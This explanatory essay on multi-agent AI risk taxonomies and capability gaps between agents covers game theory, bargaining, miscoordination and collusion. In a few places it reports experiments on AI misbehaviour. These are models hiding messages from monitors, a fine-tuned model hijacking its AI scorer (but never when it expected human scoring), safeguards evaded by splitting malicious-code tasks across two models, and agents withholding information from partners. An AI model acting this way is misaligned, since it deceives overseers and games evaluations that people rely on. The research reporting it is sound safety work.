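# Taxonomies of multi-agent AI risk and the role of capability asymmetry

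## AI agents that interact, and how their risks are classified

Multi-agent AI risks are the harms that can arise when AI agents interact. Until recently, AI safety researchers mostly studied single systems, asking, for example, whether a model gives out dangerous information or does what its developers intended. Agents belonging to different people and companies have since begun to interact, and several groups of researchers have tried to classify what can go wrong. The best-known attempt, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail and seven conditions that can lead to failure.

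### Agents and principals

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over several steps towards a goal, usually on someone's behalf. Most of today's agents combine a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with software that lets the model use tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes these agents as working in a loop in which they plan a step, take it, observe what happened and plan again. For example, a chatbot asked about Friday's flights only writes an answer, while an agent with a credit card can also compare fares, fill in the booking form, notice that the payment failed and try another airline.

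What counts as an agent is partly a matter of convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used products, using four required properties rather than adding another definition to the many in circulation. An agent must work with little supervision, break a high-level goal into parts, change something outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. The practical tests for these properties are modest, such as using tools three times in a row without help. Chess engines and self-driving cars follow a similar loop, but within a much narrower range of tasks.

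The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A shopper is the principal of a shopping assistant, and a retailer is the principal of the agent that sets its prices. Agents that share a principal often have the same goal, but agents with different principals usually don't. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can conflict even when each is perfectly aligned with the people it serves, because those people want different things.

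### Where agents of different owners meet

Reid and colleagues consider a system multi-agent if one agent can affect what another does or knows, even if the agents only edit the same file and never exchange messages. The Australian team consulted companies in mid-2026 and found none that had deliberately connected agents from several business functions. However, agents working for different employees were still liable to interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

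The best data on how often AI agents interact comes from codebases. On GitHub, the main site for sharing software, a programmer who wants to change a project submits a "pull request" for others to review. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records for signatures that AI products leave in their text and account names. They found 45,269 pull requests that one AI product had written and a different one had reviewed. The quarterly count rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. This was about 1.6% of the agent-written pull requests they identified. The counts may also overstate how often agents with different owners interact, since a single team can install both products, and humans may have reviewed the same code.

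In a marketplace, agents act for different principals. For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and an agent running on its model Claude. The agents interviewed their principals about what they wanted to buy and sell, then listed goods, haggled and closed deals with no human involvement. They made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods, which included snowboards and ping-pong balls. Commercial versions also exist, though often only one side uses an agent. Reid and colleagues mention agents from the firm Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, who for now are human. Anthropic is consulting law firms about "negotiating norms" for agents whose users want different things, according to a Financial Times report relayed in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*.

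On the open internet, an agent may meet others that its owner knows nothing about. One example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that over two million agents are registered there, though not necessarily active. They can post, comment and vote. Many are also used elsewhere, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes members that serve as personal assistants and coding agents. An agent that picks up a malicious instruction on Moltbook might carry it into that other work. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts to plant such instructions within 72 hours.

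An agent may not be able to tell that it is interacting with another agent. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

### Goals, games and outcomes

Researchers describe these encounters in terms from game theory, where a "game" is any situation in which each party's result depends partly on what the others do. Games fall into three classes according to how the parties' goals relate.

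In a common-interest game, all players rank the possible outcomes identically, as when two teammates can only win a prize together. Two rivals for one prize rank the outcomes differently, though in a sense they "want the same thing".

In a mixed-motive game, the players' goals partly agree and partly differ. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $40 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $65. Both gain from a sale at a price between those amounts, but each extra dollar in the price goes from the buyer to the seller.

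In a constant-sum game, the parties' gains always add up to the same total, so one party can gain more only if another gains less. Chess is the standard example. A win is worth one point and a draw gives each player half a point, so the total is always one point.

Most encounters between agents acting for different principals are probably mixed-motive, as most human dealings are. Research has been slow to reflect this. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected much cooperation research to focus on pure common interest and called for more work on mixed motives, where problems of trust, deception and commitment arise.

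The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the bicycle example, it includes every sale between $40 and $65 but not a failure to agree, because almost any price in that range would leave both parties better off than no sale. A deal on the frontier isn't necessarily fair, since sales at $41 and $64 are both on it and each gives almost all the gain to one party.

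An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium, since no driver gains by switching to the right. Everyone driving on the right is another, and the two are incompatible. Hammond and colleagues tested such a mismatch with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. They trained one on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle (pull over to the right) and the other on Indian rules (pull over to the left). Neither trained model drove badly by the rules it had learned, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies.

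An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. Take two agents that manage fishing fleets on one lake, with payoffs as follows:

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A overfishes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A earns more by overfishing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or overfishes (1 rather than 0), and B faces the same choice. Both therefore overfish and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. The only equilibrium is off the Pareto frontier, and A and B can reach it without making any error in reasoning.

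The classes also differ in how much an agent has to know about the others. In a two-player constant-sum game, a player that follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a minimum payoff whatever its opponent does. Developers can therefore train a strong chess program without knowing whom it will face. There is no such guarantee in the other two classes. For example, driving on the left is a good strategy only if other drivers do the same.

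### What a risk taxonomy is for

A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms into named categories. Developers can use it as a checklist of what to test, and regulators can use it to see whether anyone is responsible for preventing each harm. Reid and colleagues organise their framework around the second use, identifying who is in a position to act on each risk. The choice of categories also affects which harms get attention, since a harm with its own heading is likely to attract tests and research money, while one that is split across several headings or left out is easier to overlook.

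Taxonomies of multi-agent risk commonly separate failure modes from risk factors. A failure mode is a kind of bad outcome that interacting agents can produce. A risk factor is a condition that makes one or more failure modes more likely or more severe. In driving, for example, a collision is a failure mode and ice is a risk factor. Ice can be present all winter without a collision, and it can contribute to several kinds of accident.

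The distinction affects how a problem can be addressed. In Reid and colleagues' scheme, a preventive measure acts on the risk factor or interrupts the path from it to the failure, whereas a recovery measure detects a failure already under way and limits the damage. If two companies' agents attach different meanings to a "deadline" field, the companies can agree on a definition beforehand or on how to settle the dispute afterwards. Usage varies somewhat. Hammond and colleagues apply "risk factor" to the mechanisms that produce failures, while the Australian framework separates the condition from the mechanism.

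### The taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published on 19 February 2025, is the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its lead author is Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director. The 44 authors come from universities such as Oxford and Carnegie Mellon and companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because there are so many, the report includes a disclaimer that authorship doesn't mean agreement with every claim.

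Its scope is narrower than the title might suggest, covering only risks that first appear, become much harder to handle, or change in kind when there are several agents. It excludes risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, such as the problem of getting an individual system to pursue the goals its developers intend, which occupies much of AI safety research. It also gives almost no space to the benefits of multi-agent systems.

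Hammond and colleagues derive three failure modes from whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and how the agents' goals relate. When cooperation is desirable, the failure is miscoordination if the goals are identical and conflict if they are mixed. "Conflict" has a much broader meaning here than usual, covering any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier. A depleted fishery therefore counts as conflict even if the people fishing it were never hostile to one another. When cooperation is undesirable, as among competing sellers, the failure is collusion. The classification omits constant-sum games in which cooperation would be desirable, because the agents have nothing to gain jointly.

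| Category | In one line |
|---|---|
| **Failure modes** | |
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate |
| Conflict | Agents with partly differing goals miss an outcome that would be better for one and worse for none |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when they should not, typically at a third party's expense |
| **Risk factors** | |
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things bearing on a joint action that others do not |
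| Network effects | Small changes to agents or their connections cause large changes in the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour undesirable behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops and unpredictability |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises and so miss mutual gains, or they use commitments to threaten |
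| Emergent agency | A collection of agents acquires goals or abilities that its members lack |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attack |

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes its seven factors as "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive", and several may contribute to one incident. Hammond (2023) gave an example in an earlier talk with the same title: private information starts a conflict, the parties' reactions to each other escalate it, and a truce fails because neither side can credibly promise to keep it. The talk also listed an eighth factor, problems with training data, which has no separate heading in the paper. The paper covers undesirable dispositions that agents pick up from human data under the heading of selection pressures.

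Thirteen case studies support the scheme. Three are historical, such as the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, seven come from earlier research, and three are new experiments, run because no historical example or earlier study could be found. Such limited evidence was to be expected at the time. In *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied publication, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged.

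Both questions behind the failure modes concern what agents want and what other people want from them, not how able the agents are. Hammond and colleagues recognise that some failures come from incompetence or vulnerability rather than from agents competently pursuing their goals, and they leave these to the discussion of risk factors. Yet agents that interact are rarely equally able, since they may run on larger or smaller models, with better or worse tools and more or less computing time. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), but each family includes stronger and weaker models. Anthropic tested two Claude models in parallel runs of its office market. Employees assigned the less powerful one got worse deals and generally didn't notice. None of the ten headings in the table names a difference in ability between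 agents, so it is unclear from the table where the taxonomy covers it.

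## What it means for one agent to be more capable than another

Finding where a taxonomy covers differences in ability requires defining them. A convenient starting point is the set of strategies open to each agent. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every possible situation. The rules of a game usually allow far more strategies than a given player can think of or execute. A chess beginner may lose from a winning position because the winning plan, though legal, is beyond their ability.

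Agent A is at least as capable as agent B in a setting if A can find and carry out every strategy that B can. In set notation, this is S(B) ⊆ S(A), where S(A) and S(B) are the sets of each agent's strategies. A is strictly more capable if it can also carry out some strategy that B can't. The comparison has to hold the agents' circumstances fixed, so the test is whether A could do everything B could if A had B's information, money and permissions.

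An agent that is more capable in this sense can always copy the less capable one. It can therefore do at least as well if it chooses well from its larger set of options and the other participants would treat both agents alike. In bargaining, the other participants often treat the two differently.

### Uneven abilities

Few real pairs of agents can be ranked this way. A chess engine beats a chatbot at chess but can't write an email. Agents built on language models are uneven too, and Reid and colleagues describe their abilities as "jagged". These agents do best in software engineering, where a program can check the result at once, and worse in law or long-range planning, where mistakes take longer to surface. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models that lead the research group Epoch AI's general capability index on tasks from Epoch's own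 work. Both fell short of the group's standard for employees.

Rankings also change from one strategic situation to the next. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played five classic games against one another. The smallest Granite model, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 74.3 out of 100 in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 71.4. In a game where two firms decide how much to produce, the Qwen model scored 42.0 and the Granite model 26.0. Across all the games, model size correlated only weakly with score (0.37). The models may have been capable of better play than their scores reflect.

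Strict rankings are rare, so comparing agents one domain at a time is more practical. An agent's capability level is how well it achieves goals in a domain, given its model, tools, computing budget and speed. Capability asymmetry, or a capability gap, is a difference in capability level between interacting agents. Two agents can have gaps in both directions, for example if one is better at forecasting prices and the other at haggling.

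Some authors use a single number instead. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) defines an AI's capability as the amount of its goal it achieves per unit of resources, and uses "capability asymmetry" only for cases where AI is far more capable than humans. A single number is easier to put into a model, and dividing by resources means that an agent doesn't count as more capable just because it has more resources. But agents with different goals produce different things, so comparing their output requires a common scale, such as the Elo ratings used for chess players.

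### Where a gap comes from

Two agents can differ in capability for at least six reasons:

- The model: one agent runs on a larger or better-trained one.
- Tools and surrounding software: one agent can run code or search a database, or has better software for turning the model's output into actions.
- Computing per decision: one agent reasons for longer before it acts.
- Speed: one agent acts sooner. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later.
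- Number of copies: one agent can run as a thousand instances that approach a thousand sellers at once.
- Memory: one agent keeps track of what it has already tried and learned.

An agent's software and memory can matter as much as its model. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's results for one model with two kinds of surrounding software. With the standard kind, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and its best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates a similar jump for an earlier OpenAI model.

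These sources can also substitute for one another. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from "low" to "max" lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard software, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% with the other software. The model an agent runs on is therefore a poor guide to how capable it is, even though most commercial agents share a few model families.

### What belongs to the agent and what to its position

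Imagining that two agents swap places helps to separate capability from other advantages. Each agent would keep its capability but leave behind its money, permissions and bargaining position. They would also keep their dispositions, which differ from capability because they concern what an agent tends to do among the things it can do. Each of these distinctions has a hard case.

Resources are things an agent can spend or hand over, such as money or goods. A rich agent can overpay for something that a more capable agent can't afford. Money is harder to classify when it buys computing power, because the agent can then reason for longer or run more copies of itself. A sensible rule is to count money as a resource until the agent has spent it on computing power it can use in the interaction.

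Permissions are what others allow an agent to do. A mediocre purchasing agent with authority to sign contracts can close deals that a brilliant one with read-only access can't. Reid and colleagues group tools and permissions under the term "action space", which makes sense for securing a system but hides the difference between the two. Persuasion blurs that difference further because it lets an agent get more done than its formal permissions suggest. In the "confused deputy" problem from computer security, for example, an agent without a permission persuades one that has it to act on its behalf.

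A party's bargaining position depends on what it would get if talks failed and what it can withhold from the other side or inflict on it. This can be separate from capability. In Mohseni's example, an AI with capability κ can either give humans a share x of all resources in return for working with them, or keep everything and work alone at a fraction θ of its full productivity. It gains from the deal if κ(1 − x) > κθ. The κ cancels because a more capable AI gets proportionally more both with and without the deal, so the AI's bargaining position depends on how much it needs the humans. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that more capable AI will need them less. Speed is harder to classify. Mohseni counts it towards bargaining power, along with patience, but a fast agent would be fast in any bargaining position, which is a reason to treat speed as capability.

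Differences in disposition can look like differences in ability. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Mammadli and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Granite model kept going in 96% of rounds, while the 3- and 30-billion versions never did. The 8-billion model scored much worse, though it could presumably have swerved as easily as the other two. Greater ability also doesn't seem to make models more disposed to mislead. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compared twelve models in simulated businesses and found essentially no correlation (−0.07) between a model's profit rank when working alone and how often its messages to other agents were misaligned, though with only twelve models it could have missed a moderate correlation.

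A model's refusals are better classed as disposition than as a lack of capability, although a user might as well treat a model that reliably declines to write malicious code as unable to write it. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker split such jobs between a strong model with strict safeguards and a weaker one whose safeguards had been disabled. Single models produced the vulnerable code the attacker wanted less than 3% of the time, while the pair did so 43% of the time. The strong model therefore already had much of the necessary skill.

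### The level and the gap

When a better model comes out, the agents that adopt it become more capable, but whether the gap between agents grows depends on which ones adopt it. Suppose two agents score 60 and 40 in some domain. If both gain 20 points, both are more capable and the gap stays at 20. If only the stronger one gains 20, the gap doubles to 40. If only the weaker one does, the gap disappears.

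Writing on multi-agent risk often conflates the overall level of capability with the gap between agents. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as the general capabilities of AI systems improve, and warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. Both forecasts concern the level and leave open what happens if only one agent improves. Some of the evidence also concerns the level. In one experiment they cite, language models tried to pass hidden messages while being monitored by equally capable overseers. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, so hidden communication became easier as the level rose, even without a gap between senders and overseers. Mohseni's paper has "capability asymmetry" in its title but mostly discusses what happens "as AI capability grows". That wording is harmless in an argument where only the AI's capability grows, but it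 would mislead in a market where everyone upgrades.

An experiment can separate the effect of the agents' capability level from the effect of the gap between them by pairing weak agents with weak ones, strong with strong, and strong with weak. Comparing the two matched pairs shows the effect of the level, and comparing the mixed pair with them shows what the gap adds.

### When a gap pays off: matching pennies

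A more capable agent doesn't always get better results. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. One of them, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the coins agree and loses a point if they differ. If the other player alternates between heads and tails, the matcher wins every round once it spots the pattern. But if the other player tosses a fair coin, the matcher wins half the rounds on average, however capable it is, so its average gain is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

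In technical terms, the alternating player is exploitable and the coin-tosser isn't. But playing at random also means that the coin-tosser wins nothing from opponents with obvious patterns.

To study a weaker player that can't randomize during the game, game theorists use finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the player's move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. A player that alternates between two moves, for example, is a machine with two states. A player may pick its machine at random before the game, but the machine then determines every move. Since such a machine has limited memory, one might expect any larger machine to learn to predict its moves and beat it.

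*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) proved that a moderately larger machine gains almost nothing. If both machines grow without limit, the average result approaches that of a single round between ideal players, which is zero in matching pennies. This is true even if the larger machine's size is a polynomial in the smaller one's, such as its square or cube. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) states the exact condition, which is that the logarithm of the larger size, divided by the smaller size, goes to zero, so a lasting advantage takes an exponentially larger machine.

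For matching pennies, they put the threshold for near-total victory at about 2ᵏ states against an opponent with k. With 2.001ᵏ states the stronger machine wins almost every round in the long run, and with 1.999ᵏ it comes close. To get a sense of the scale, take a weaker machine with 100 states. The cube of 100 is a million, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. (The theorems describe what happens as the machines grow, so the figures are only illustrative.)

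The stronger machine needs to be so large because it has to play against an unknown opponent. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, describes Ben-Porath's method as guess-and-check. The stronger machine plays the best reply to the first machine on a list of all possible opponents, and moves on to the next machine whenever it loses a round. The list is enormous, since there are n²ⁿ⁺¹ × 2ⁿ possible opponents with n states. Makarov found a method that needs only about 2ⁿ states, multiplied by a polynomial, and showed that no method can work with substantially fewer than 2ⁿ. The stronger machine needs only n states against a known opponent, and n² if only the opponent's starting state is unknown.

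This makes the result less reassuring for the weaker party. An agent built on a publicly available model is hardly unknown to an opponent, who can buy access to the same model and practise against it. The theorem also assumes that the weaker player uses its limited size optimally, which real agents often fail to do. On the other hand, the stronger machine's advantage applies to the long run. Neyman and Spencer did not establish how long it takes to outguess the opponent, and many real negotiations last only a few rounds.

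### When weakness helps

Matching pennies is a constant-sum game, but in mixed-motive games greater capability can be a handicap. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that intelligence, skill and wealth are "by no means universal advantages" when two parties bargain over how to divide a gain.

His main example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer then makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would lose $2,000 ($20,000 − $17,000 − $5,000), so he would rather not buy. If the seller would still gain from a sale at $16,000, the sensible response is to accept that price, so the buyer gets a better result by making some of his own options worse.

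Other kinds of weakness can also strengthen a bargaining position. A purchasing agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months is in as strong a position as the buyer with the bet. A negotiator who can't receive messages can't be deterred by the other side's final offer. And a threat has no effect on someone who isn't intelligent enough to understand it.

A player can do better with fewer strategies if the other side knows what the player can't do and adjusts to it. But if both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, they end up with no deal.

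Only some of Schelling's cases involve capability in the sense of what an agent can find and carry out. The board's spending limit concerns permission, and the bet changes the buyer's incentives. Failing to understand a threat is a lack of ability, which a clever agent may find hard to fake. As Schelling observed, a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. But agents can also be better or worse at making convincing commitments. An agent that can bind itself in a way the other side can verify gets the benefit of a limit without being limited in general. If both sides can do this, the advantage tends to go to whoever commits first.

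## Miscoordination, conflict and collusion when the agents are unequal

The two questions from which Hammond and colleagues derive their three failure modes form a grid:

| Is cooperation wanted? | How do the agents' goals relate? | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Identical | Miscoordination |
| Yes | Partly agree, partly differ | Conflict |
| Yes | Opposed | None |
| No | Any of the above | Collusion |

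Collusion is most familiar among competing sellers, whose goals partly differ, but the term also covers agents that share a goal their principals would object to.

Capability plays no part in the grid, so a buyer's agent and a seller's agent belong in the "conflict" row whether they are evenly matched or one can predict every offer the other will make. Classing incompetence and vulnerability under the risk factors works well enough for an agent that misreads a message, but less well for exploitation, where one agent gains by using a weakness in how another decides. The stronger agent competently pursues its goal, which suggests a failure mode, while the weaker one fails through incompetence, which suggests a risk factor.

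### Do more capable agents fail less?

Hammond and colleagues predict that miscoordination will ease because AI systems will get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Agents with identical goals have no motive to lie to each other, so one can announce what it will do and the rest can adjust. Coordination remains hard when agents can't communicate, for example because a decision takes a split second. In conflict and collusion, the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want, so greater capability may make things worse.

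The evidence on miscoordination is mixed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested groups of ten copies of the same model on a task in which agents lost nothing by helping each other. Each agent had jobs that required pieces of information held by others. A public directory listed who held what, and an agent that sent a piece kept its own copy. The agents were told to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program that always requested information, answered requests and submitted jobs promptly completed about 204 jobs in 20 rounds. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of that number, and copies of the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Across eight models from 2025, general capability barely predicted the score (a correlation of 0.16), though eight is a small sample.

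To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and use it. When software made the requests and o3 only answered them, it reached 15%. The copies of o3 were withholding information even though they gained nothing by it. It isn't obvious where this failure belongs in the grid. If agents don't in practice pursue the common goal they were given, their goals aren't identical, and there is less reason to expect greater skill to solve the problem. A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information, while explicit instructions helped models that were merely inept.

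A test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) fits the forecast better. Groups of four agents discussed decisions such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, and individual members held the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

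Capability seems to be a poor predictor of conflict. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while cooperation by Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Both companies' models became more capable, so capability alone can't explain the opposite trends. Affonso attributes the differences to training.

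These tests, like the forecast, concern the general level of capability, and the reasoning changes if only one agent improves. Announcing a plan might still work, since the followers only have to understand it. A wider capability gap could even make conflict rarer, if conflict means an outcome off the Pareto frontier, because an agent strong enough to dictate terms may waste very little.

### Efficient but lopsided outcomes

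Suppose two agents have 100 units to divide between them, and consider three ways their dealings might end:

| What happens | Stronger agent gets | Weaker agent gets | Wasted | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They haggle at length and then split what is left | 40 | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| The stronger agent imposes its terms | 95 | 5 | 0 | No |
| The weaker agent refuses those terms | 0 | 0 | 100 | Yes |

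The 40/40 split counts as conflict because both agents would have preferred 50/50. Although the weaker agent would much rather have 40 than 5, the 95/5 split doesn't count as conflict, because the weaker agent could only get more if the stronger one got less. If the weaker agent rejects the 95/5 split, the result becomes a conflict, so the scheme counts a failure only once the weaker agent resists.

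Extortion raises the same difficulty. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict, and one of their examples is hacking another AI system to limit its resources. Suppose an agent threatens to do this unless its victim pays 10 units. If the victim refuses and is attacked, the damage puts the outcome off the frontier. If the victim pays, the attacker receives the 10 units and nothing is destroyed. The only waste is whatever the attacker spent on making the threat credible, so the less an agent has to spend on threats, the less its extortion looks like conflict.

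The definition is still reasonable, because anyone who knows the agents' preferences can check whether an outcome is on the frontier without deciding what is fair or comparing one party's gains with another's. A 95/5 split may also be deserved if one side did 95% of the work, and an agent that gets its user a good price is doing its job. Calling the split a failure requires a further standard, such as the deal that two equally capable agents would have reached from the same positions. If that deal is 50/50, the capability gap has left the weaker agent 45 units worse off. Hammond and colleagues mention principles for dividing gains, but mainly as a way to stop agents from making incompatible demands.

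A defender of the definition could add that lopsided deals are inefficient in the long run, because people who keep losing will stop using agents and both sides will miss out on later gains. Some exploitation would then count as conflict, but only if the losers notice that they are losing, and employees with the weaker model in Anthropic's office market generally didn't.

### Agentic inequality

Hammond and colleagues discuss lopsided outcomes as "agentic inequality" in the part of their report on ethics. They warn that as people delegate more decisions, stronger or more numerous agents might persuade, out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones, leading to a world in which "might makes right". They add that some of this might be hard to address through regulation or safety measures. In early 2025 they thought AI capabilities were not distributed much more unequally than other internet services.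 They expected this could change as models relied more on computing power at the time of use, since users could then buy better performance more directly. They call for agents that can withstand strategic efforts by more powerful ones, and suggest elsewhere that governments subsidise access to AI.

The passage shows that Hammond and colleagues did not overlook the 95/5 split, but it only partly answers the objection. It sits outside the ten headings, and they label their case studies by failure mode and risk factor, so agentic inequality has no case study. A developer who used the taxonomy as a checklist could test for all ten headings without pairing a strong agent with a weak one.

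The ethics passage is also mainly about inequality between people, which is a different problem from exploitation between agents. A student with a clever agent might exploit a large company's outdated one, and this could even reduce inequality. Subsidised access would help people who can't afford a good agent, but it wouldn't protect the company. Hammond and colleagues come closer to addressing exploitation between agents under safety, where they point out that deploying agents that exploit others could bring "huge advantages", for instance if the agents learn an opponent's weaknesses over repeated encounters.

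*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025), which Hammond later co-wrote, treats the subject more fully. It distinguishes between whether people can use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many they can run. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues argue that differences in capability could lead directly to worse outcomes for the weaker party in a negotiation. They also argue that existing law is poorly suited to the problem, because a disadvantage can build up from many small asymmetries without any single clear wrong. They don't settle which gaps are unacceptable, noting that societies already tolerate large differences in access to legal and financial advice, and they give no test for when a lopsided deal counts as a failure. They also leave open how to measure a strong agent's ability to manipulate a weak one.

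It's also unclear how much worse agents would make inequality. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the worse-equipped agent predictably loses in negotiations, but leaves open whether this inequality is more troubling than existing kinds. Agents might also weaken the hold online platforms have over their users.

### Can a strong agent work with a weak one?

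When a strong agent and a weak one share a goal, the strong one has no reason to exploit its partner, but it can still coordinate badly if it acts as though the weak one were equally capable.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied this using chess teams of two. Before each move, a coin toss decided which member would play it, and the two couldn't consult. The weak member was Maia, a program that imitates human players at roughly the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. The usual strong member was Leela, a superhuman chess engine. Hamade and colleagues built three replacements for Leela that took Maia's habits into account.

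All three replacements' teams outscored the team of Leela and Maia. The best replacement chose the move with the best average prospects, given who might play the next two turns. Its team took about 66% of the points, though it took only 14% alone against Leela. Another replacement scored under 1% alone against Leela, yet its team still won. A second Maia in Leela's place did not do the same, so being closer to Maia's level does not by itself explain these results. Leela tends to play moves that are excellent if followed up correctly, but Maia often can't find the follow-up.

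This complicates the definition of miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues measure it by how far the agents fall short of the optimum, but for an unequal team the optimum could be either the best result with perfect play from everyone or the best result given what the weak member can do. Leela is miscoordinating by the second standard, even though its individual moves are better than those of the agents that beat it.

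The adapted agents also drew more mistakes from the opposing team's Maia than Leela did. Predicting a weak player's errors is useful both for helping that player and for beating it, so training agents to be considerate partners may also make them better at exploiting weaker players. The agent that looked ahead could consult working models of the other players, which agents usually lack when they meet strangers.

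Language models have to work out what a partner understands as they go. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on mazes. Two agents each saw about half of a maze and had to agree on every move. Many models that solved mazes well alone did much worse when paired with a copy of themselves. In one exchange, two copies of Grok-3 read the same coordinates differently, one putting the row first and the other the column.

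In mixed pairs, the result depended heavily on which agent started the conversation. In two opening messages that Davidson and colleagues compared, the stronger model, o3, set out a full scheme for describing the maze and asked for the information it lacked, while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but proposed no scheme. Having a stronger model begin and then hand over to a weaker one closed much of the gap between working alone and working together. A capable agent that goes first can apparently compensate for a weak partner by settling the conventions early.

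### Partner or victim

Collusion requires at least two cooperating agents and usually harms someone else. A weak agent can be a partner in the collusion or a victim of it. A small seller whose agent follows a large rival's price increase is a partner, because it earns more at its customers' expense, though it may be a poorly treated one if the larger seller takes nearly all the extra profit.

The distinction is especially important when one AI system monitors another. Many proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on an overseer model to check another model's work, and Hammond and colleagues warn that collusion between the two would undermine such schemes. An overseer can also fail because the agent it is checking fools it. The humans relying on the overseer get the same false assurance in both cases, but fooling the overseer isn't collusion, because the two agents never cooperated. It isn't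 miscoordination or conflict either, because nobody wanted the overseer and the agent to work together. Hammond and colleagues cover attacks on overseers under multi-agent security.

To test such an attack, they trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways of manipulating other models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible on a scale from 0 to 10. It tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases when it expected another model to do the scoring, and succeeded in getting a score of 1,000. It never tried this when it expected a human. The scorer was the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model, so the model under attack can be the larger one.

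Whether the overseer is colluding or being fooled affects the remedy. Restricting the channels between two agents makes it harder for them to collude, but it does little to protect an overseer that can be fooled by the work it has to read, which needs to be made harder to fool.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

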